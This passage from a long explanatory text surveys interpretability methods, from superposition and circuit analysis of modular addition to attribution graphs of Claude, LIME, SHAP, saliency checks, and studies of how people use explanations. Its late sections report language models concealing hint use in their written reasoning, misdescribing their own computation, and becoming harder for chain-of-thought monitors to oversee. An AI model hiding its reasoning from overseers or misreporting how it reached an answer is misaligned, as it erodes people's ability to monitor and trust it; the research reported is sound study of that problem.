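This trade-off is worthwhile if such cases are rare. If each feature is independently inactive 90% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 8% of cases, compared with 26% when each is inactive 80% of the time. The network makes some errors in those cases, but it can represent three extra features. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never benefits from this trade-off, because it cannot filter out the interference.

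Larger networks can store far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But storing features is easier than using them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features must have a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. For some families of tasks, a network also needs more neurons to compute the answers than to store them.

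Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly a quirk of their set-up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some learned features are also more complicated than a single direction. Whatever the geometry, if a network has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so an analyst who studies neurons one at a time will see mixtures of features.

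### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and giving the remainder, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it took around 10,000 rounds of training to become accurate on the pairs it had not seen.

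It had learned to turn addition into rotation. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the two angles using school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This gives the angle for the sum. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Here k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.

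With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.4.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found the expected waves throughout the network, and in 433 of its 512 neurons, a single value of k accounted for most of each neuron's activity. When they replaced those 433 neurons with the formulas, the network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. So the formulas described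 what the network computed, and the rest of the output mostly hurt its performance.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the rotation method had been developing for thousands of rounds before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Someone watching only that accuracy would have concluded that the network was still just memorising.

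This took a great deal of manual work on a task with a known mathematical structure, and the analysts had to recognise the waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that analysts can miss a readable pattern by looking for the wrong waves. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a dense, less readable method, which the paper attributes to analysing them with a tool suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper analysed the network in terms of these exponents, the same kind of sparse, readable pattern appeared. A network that looks unreadable may therefore be readable under a description that nobody has tried yet.

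### The clock and the pizza

A successful explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two slightly different transformers to add modulo 59. One used the rotation method, which they call the clock. They had fixed the other's attention to always weight both numbers equally, and it used a different method, which they call the pizza.

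The pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network was right every time with three.

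An analyst who assumed that both networks used the clock could easily have missed the mistake. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its outputs, while the pizza formula explained 99%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports similar overlap in artificial examples, where each method's formula explained 81% of the variation in outputs produced by the other method. A figure like that therefore cannot show which method a network uses. A better test focuses on cases where the two accounts make different predictions. In a pizza network, confidence in the right answer depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are, but it depends on this much less in a clock network.

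McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the two methods are versions of one algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of answers that includes the correct one, and only the correct one lies in all the sets. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

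Both descriptions can be right because they explain different things. The shared algorithm explains how any of these networks can add. But to predict which sums a damaged or badly trained network will get wrong, an analyst still has to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza method.

### Several circuits in one network

A harder problem arises when one network supports several conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, the rule for the staircase light. The network was small, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit within the limits of their search. They found 85 circuits that gave the right output in every case. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 536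 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that could be carrying it out. This approach includes a causal test, in which the analyst changes the neurons' values and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed the test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

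When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons.

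These results come from very small networks doing very simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. The number of circuits found also depends on how strict the test is. Theirs checks only whether a circuit works by itself, so a circuit can pass even if the full network doesn't rely on it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, that was enough to carry a task. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, needed three, because no pair was enough. In each of the other language models compared, exactly one pair was enough. All the models were at least 98.9% accurate on the task.

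Finding a unique smallest set is encouraging, but the models differed, so an explanation may no longer hold after a company retrains its model, even if the new version scores just as well.

Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Similarly, if every candidate circuit gives the same output for every application, a bank can use any of them to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision. But the choice of circuit matters to a regulator who wants to know whether the network works out an applicant's sex as an intermediate step, because only some of the circuits may include that step.

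### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. Researchers instead begin by trying to undo superposition, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that they train on the activity of the first. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer for each word.
2. Train the autoencoder to convert each record into the strengths of a much larger number of learned features, and then to rebuild the record from those strengths.
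3. During training, penalise both errors in the rebuilt record and the use of many features at once.
4. Collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and give it a name that fits them.

The penalty in the third step lets the autoencoder separate features that share neurons. In the pentagon, an arrow of length 0.62 pointing at feature 2 could mean that feature 2 is active with a strength of 0.62, or that features 1 and 3 are both active with a strength of 1. Both interpretations rebuild the record perfectly. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 0.62 for the first interpretation and 2 for the second, so the autoencoder uses the first. That is usually right if features are rarely active together, but it is wrong whenever features 1 and 3 are both active.

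The names in the last step also depend on judgement. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that researchers who speak of "the" feature for a medical condition are grouping several internal representations that differ slightly in content but play roughly the same role.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how a model uses them, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025). These graphs trace the steps from a prompt to the next word of the answer. To build them, they first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses the activity entering one layer of neurons to predict the output of that layer and later ones, so its features can stand in for the model's neurons. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million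 features, with an average of 235 active for each word or part of a word.

For a given prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with these features and add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They also freeze the model's attention, meaning how much each word draws on earlier words, at its values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a connecting weight. If the strength is 2 and the weight is 0.4, the first feature contributes 0.8 to the second. A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions to it.

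Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program removes the least influential ones, and the researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

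The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes a model prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

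### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test because everyone knows a correct method. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

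The last-digit path works like a memorised table, with separate features for combinations such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a single unit cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly. A unit that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same limit prevents a weighted sum from matching the staircase light.

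Interventions supported the view that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened but the estimate near 92 largely remained, and the model confidently answered 98. The final 8 would make sense if the model were now adding 9 to 9. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, and it answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but was a less reliable guide to the new value.

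The model also uses these features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

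When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one people learn at school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights to get answers right. A reader comparing the answer with the explanation would find nothing wrong, because the answer was correct and the explanation described a valid way to reach it.

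Other models may use other methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that works on decimal digits and can handle any kind of addition. It argues that finding such a general method is a reason to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude's method as a set of rough heuristics that together reach the right answer. Such heuristics give less assurance about unfamiliar sums.

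### How much the graphs explain

A medical example is closer to the questions a hospital might have to answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its answer was disturbed vision. The graph showed that her pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, the other diagnosis represented in the model.

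A doctor could use that account to judge whether the suggestion rested on sound reasons. But that case followed a textbook pattern, and another was less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared two diagnoses or reached the suggestion in a simpler way.

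Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose which examples to publish, so the published cases can't show how often the method would work on typical user questions.

Researchers have measured some of the gaps. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error in reconstructing neuron activity was 21.7% on the researchers' scale. In a smaller research model, the replacement's next word matched the original's only half the time when it ran without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues also score how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than the corrections, which nobody can interpret. One example graph scored 0.80 on a measure that gives credit for partial explanations and 0.61 on a stricter one.

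The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In the graph for a prompt that asked for the initials of "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it acted mainly by directing the model's attention, which the graph cannot show.

A graph can also be easy to read because it leaves out steps. On a prompt pairing cities with countries, an older version of the method produced a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another in successive layers. The newer version combined them into a single step. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage for the reader, but warn that the replacement may work differently from the model it replaces. When they altered a feature in both, the effects were reasonably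 similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

This work takes so long that people could examine only a limited number of decisions. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, but needs more time for the experiments that check it. At that rate, a company could investigate a disputed answer, but not every answer its model gives.

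These results also describe a lightweight model from October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance, so success with Haiku is weak evidence that the same methods can explain the strongest models of late 2026. They warn against relying on the graphs to certify that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance of missing the computation that matters. A suspicious step in a graph can be informative, but a graph without one is only modest reassurance that the model is safe.

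### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can try to make a network easier to interpret while training it, rather than analysing it afterwards. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that networks are hard to interpret largely because each neuron connects to so many others. They point to Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which gives every neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalises connections during training, so that neurons that work together tend to group into separate modules. Its developers reported better interpretability with a slight loss in performance, but only on small tasks.

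The pentagon suggests why the loss might be larger elsewhere. If each feature had to have its own neuron, a network with two neurons could store only two features instead of five, and storing all five would require a network two and a half times as wide. The loss from avoiding superposition therefore depends on how many rare features a task requires. It may be small for a table with 20 columns, and much larger for a language model that has to recognise obscure people, places and turns of phrase.

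Seet and colleagues also propose computer hardware that would penalize dense connections, so that designers would have to build models with more local connections. They argue by analogy with additive models and decision trees, which also keep features mostly separate, but they have not shown that such hardware could train a competitive language model.

These experiments distinguish explaining a model from controlling it. In activation steering, an operator adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs, which can shift its behaviour without retraining. This requires only that the direction has a stable effect, and it can fail where the effect varies between inputs. An organisation may therefore be able to correct a model's behaviour without being able to explain it.

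## Experiments that test explanations and the people who use them

A data scientist who needs to explain one loan decision will rarely trace circuits inside a network, because running a ready-made explanation program on the finished model is much easier. The program always returns an answer, but for a complex model there is usually nothing to check that answer against. Researchers therefore build test cases where they already know the right explanation, for example by planting a false clue in the training data, and see whether the program finds it. They also run experiments on people, because even a correct explanation is of little use to someone who misreads it.

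### How LIME and SHAP produce an attribution

LIME explains a single output by fitting a linear model to the complex model's behaviour around the case in question. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, changing some of the features at random.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Give each copy more weight the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

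The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a score rises with income up to £40,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns £41,000, copies with incomes between £40,500 and £41,500 would give income a weight of zero, while copies with incomes between £20,000 and £60,000 would give it a positive weight.

LIME's explanation also depends on chance, because each run uses different altered copies of the case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Replacing exact ages with age bands changed LIME's ranking of the features less than running LIME again did. According to the paper, the ranking may look stable only because random variation hid a real effect.

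SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features by revealing them in every possible order. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of default for borrowers who have high debts and no steady salary, and a 10% risk for everyone else. In the reference group, half of the borrowers have high debts and a quarter, independently, lack a steady salary. One borrower in eight therefore has both problems, and the average prediction is 15%. For an applicant with both problems, SHAP divides the 35 percentage points between the average and the applicant's 50% prediction among the two features.

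- If the debts come first, the average prediction rises from 15% to 20%, because a quarter of borrowers with high debts lack a salary. Adding the missing salary raises it to 50%. Debt gets 5 points and salary gets 30.
- If the salary comes first, the average rises from 15% to 30%, and adding the debts raises it to 50%. Salary gets 15 points and debt gets 20.

Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for debt and 22.5 for salary. Yet the model predicts 50% only when both facts hold, and changing either would lower the predicted risk to 10%. Salary gets more points only because fewer people in the reference group lack one. If half of them lacked one, each feature would get 15 points. A bank can therefore change the explanation by choosing a different reference group, without changing the model.

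With 20 features, programs would have to evaluate about a million combinations, so they take shortcuts. *XALIGN* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample and how TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

### Image explanations and randomised networks

For images, many explanation programs produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels most relevant to the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test for these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and made the map again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

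The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, so both methods failed the test. GradCAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a slight change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, had lost their relation to the original map almost at once.

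A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps. A highlighted outline of a bird can therefore mislead people into thinking that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because the same outline can appear when the network has learned nothing that helps it recognise new images.

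*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. It used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Failing the original test on one task therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless on others. But a map that stays the same when a network's weights are randomised can't help anyone find a fault in that network on that task.

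### Planted false cues

In LIME's best-known success, the explanations showed that a network that seemed to recognise wolves was relying on the snow in the background. This is easy to see once someone points it out, but a person checking a new model doesn't know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was to estimate the age of a patient's bones from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag as a shortcut. To check that networks had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and kept only the networks that then answered "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They compared these with normal networks, which the tag affected less than 10%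 of the time.

On the scale used to score the similarity of maps, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. When the X-ray contained a tag, maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to this ideal, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. On X-rays without a tag, the maps did not reveal that the network relied on tags.

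The methods also produced false alarms. On tagged X-rays, maps of the normal networks matched the "only the tag" map with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks did not use the tag. In a similar test on dog breeds, the scores were 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer could easily have rejected a sound network on that evidence. When the researchers used a blurred background as the false cue, every attribution method performed poorly, even if the tester knew about the blur.

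A map of an untagged X-ray can't show the tag, because an explanation based on the features of one image can only point to something in that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looked for the cue in the training data instead. The researchers planted a coloured or patterned patch in training photographs of sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by the patch. GradCAM could not reveal this from a misclassified photograph that had no patch. A method that traced the error to particular training photographs, and to particular pixels within them, did find the patch. A hospital that buys a model without access to its training data can't use this method.

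*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective. It proposes a way to score every type on one scale when the tester does not know the cue. Newer methods still need the same checks. *Hide and Seek* (2026) gradually increased the share of images with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100%. As a network came to rely on the shortcut, an explanation should have given less credit to the real content of the image. On a set of celebrity photographs, one existing method gave it more. The credit for real content correlated at −0.84 with the network's accuracy on clean images, when the correlation should have been strongly positive. The method explains a network through a second, simpler model, and that model produced arbitrarily large weights once the network had stopped using the real content. On another set of images the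 correlation was −0.28, which could have been due to chance.

### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods, hoping the results will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy making refusal more likely and another showed it making refusal less likely.

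The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. One held records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, where each word was a feature, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.

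On photographs, the methods agreed more when they scored whole regions than when they scored single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On the two tables of personal records, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression. This fits the argument that complexity makes a model harder to question, although the methods also disagreed about logistic regression.

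Two explanations of a model can conflict and both be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the methods people compare compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives the example of an XGBoost model trained to predict a random number from 20 other random numbers. There was nothing to learn, but the model found chance patterns in the small training set. SHAP correctly gave the features credit, because the model used them. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces accuracy on new data, correctly gave them none, because they did not help the model predict. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs the kind of answer SHAP gave, while an economist who wants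 to know whether postcodes predict default needs the kind permutation importance gave.

Even two versions of SHAP can conflict. Suppose a model uses only income, but all high-income borrowers live in the north of a town and all other borrowers live in the south. One version measures how the prediction changes when the address changes and the income stays the same, so it gives the address no credit. Another uses the prediction one would expect from knowing only the address. Since the address reveals the income, the two features share the credit equally. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that related features can cause such disagreement even when a model contains no interactions. In a discrimination case, one lawyer could truthfully say that the address had no effect on the score, while the other presented a correctly computed SHAP chart that gave it half the credit.

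*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference case and have run long enough for their results to settle before treating a difference between them as a real conflict. *XALIGN* argues that when methods agree, the explanation is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, though the relationship it describes may still be wrong or not causal.

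Explanations can also differ because the models do. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × missed payments − 100 × share of credit used

Li trained five kinds of model that all predicted these scores with low error, then calculated each feature's average SHAP value. The formula gives the correct values. For example, the number of inquiries is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so it is on average 2.5 away from its mean, and its correct value is 2.5 × 15 = 37.5.

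| Feature | Correct value | Random forest | Support vector machine | Simple neural network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Share of credit used | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Missed payments | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

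The table is less alarming than Li's conclusion that no single explanation can be relied on. Inquiries correctly rank first and history second for all five models. For two models, the last two features are in the wrong order, but their correct values are almost equal. The differences may also come from the models rather than from SHAP, because each model had learned a slightly different function.

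The spread can be wider on real data. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained many models to predict a car's actions from the objects around it, and kept 100 tree ensembles and 32 neural networks that each performed about as well as the others of their type. The rankings of the features behind the same prediction differed substantially between models. An investigator who explains one such model learns about that model, but should be careful about drawing conclusions about real driving from it.

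### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Anyone can read these steps, and no second program is involved, but they may not be the steps that produced the answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, for instance, it described carrying the 1, but researchers found a different method inside the network.

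*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the mechanism the model used. Researchers can rarely observe that mechanism, so they look for inconsistencies. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", with a plausible argument each time. It probably has a tendency to answer yes that appears in neither argument.

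In 2025 Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used hints to measure this kind of omission. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, a faithful account should mention the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account may still be incomplete. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

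Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models mentioned the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. They were least likely to mention a hint that drew on their own earlier answer (35.5%) or on the user's opinion (53.9%). How developers trained a model mattered more than its size, which suggests that they can reduce the problem.

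Which text a person can see also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A less striking explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

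These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The test also covers only planted hints, so a model that mentions every hint might still leave out other biases that influence its answers.

An incomplete account can still be useful to someone watching for misconduct. If a model writes that it intends to falsify a test result, that text is valuable evidence even if it omits much else. But such monitoring works only if the model has to write its plans down. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure what models can work out without writing any steps. GPT-5.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person a little over three minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time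 had doubled roughly every year for six years, and the paper's median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative.

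Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose on five points, including whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful and how much it helps a monitor catch harmful behaviour. Each point was covered by at least one company, but no company covered all five. Most of the results come from the companies' private tests, so they are hard for outsiders to check. A hospital or bank that wants to rely on a model's written reasoning in late 2026 therefore has less assurance than it might have had from an older, weaker model.

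### How people use explanations

The study with the hospital tags also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at a network that identified dog breeds and said how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible false cues. The median ratings were:

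| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Network using a false cue, no warning | Network using a false cue, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the faulty network. The saliency map and the concept scores raised some doubt, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop a company from using the network. With a warning, only the concept scores led to a rejection. That method tests how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, such as stripes, so it works best for someone who already suspects the right concept. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped people no more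 than seeing the most similar training images.

Professionals are not necessarily better at judging explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant, and participants judged 68% of the pairs to be mostly or completely in disagreement. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no answer. They often preferred KernelSHAP, but its popularity is not evidence that it was right in the case before them. The choice of method matters even more because other researchers have shown that a model's owner can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations to conceal bias.

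Using a model simple enough to need no separate explanation may not avoid these problems. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people could predict the output of a clear model with two features better than that of other models, but were no better at catching its mistakes. Krishna and colleagues state this finding more strongly, saying that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting errors. People can know what a model will do without knowing when it is wrong, because recognizing a mistake requires some independent idea of the right answer.

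Bell and colleagues questioned in 2022 whether simple models are easier to understand. In two public-policy settings, they measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. By these measures, black-box models could be as explainable as interpretable ones, and they found no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy. They suggest that interpretable models also have weaknesses, and that extra information about a model can confuse people. This supports Koike's suspicion about additive models with dozens of plots. The results don't show that a black box's explanation is true, since a person can understand a misleading summary.

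People who have to defend a model's results still tend to want a model they can understand. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, asked cost experts at a German car manufacturer to choose between models for estimating a new product's cost. The experts preferred the most accurate model, a tree ensemble, in only a few situations. They mostly chose linear regression or a method that compares the product with similar past ones.

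Explainability mattered most to the experts when a project was unpredictable or at an early stage, when the estimate covered a complete product, and when the estimated cost was far from the target. In these situations, colleagues are likely to challenge the figure and the expert has to explain it. But the study measured what the experts preferred, not whether the readable models led to better decisions. Two ways of measuring how much they valued explainability also gave different results.

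Laboratory tasks like these leave out much of what happens when someone oversees a real system. The people judging dog breeds had nothing to lose from a wrong recommendation. They also saw a faulty network far more often than a hospital's staff probably would, and attention tends to fade when errors are rare. On the other hand, a loan officer, unlike a participant, can telephone the applicant, ask a colleague or look up what happened to similar borrowers.

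Some failures in the laboratory are better evidence than others of how people will perform at work. If people miss a false cue after a researcher has warned them about it and given them time to look, they are unlikely to find an unknown one during a busy shift. If they fail only because they don't know the subject, such as dogs, a specialist might do better. Success is harder to generalize from, because a person who can predict a two-feature model in an experiment may stop checking it after six months in which it has nearly always been right.

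### AI agents as readers of models

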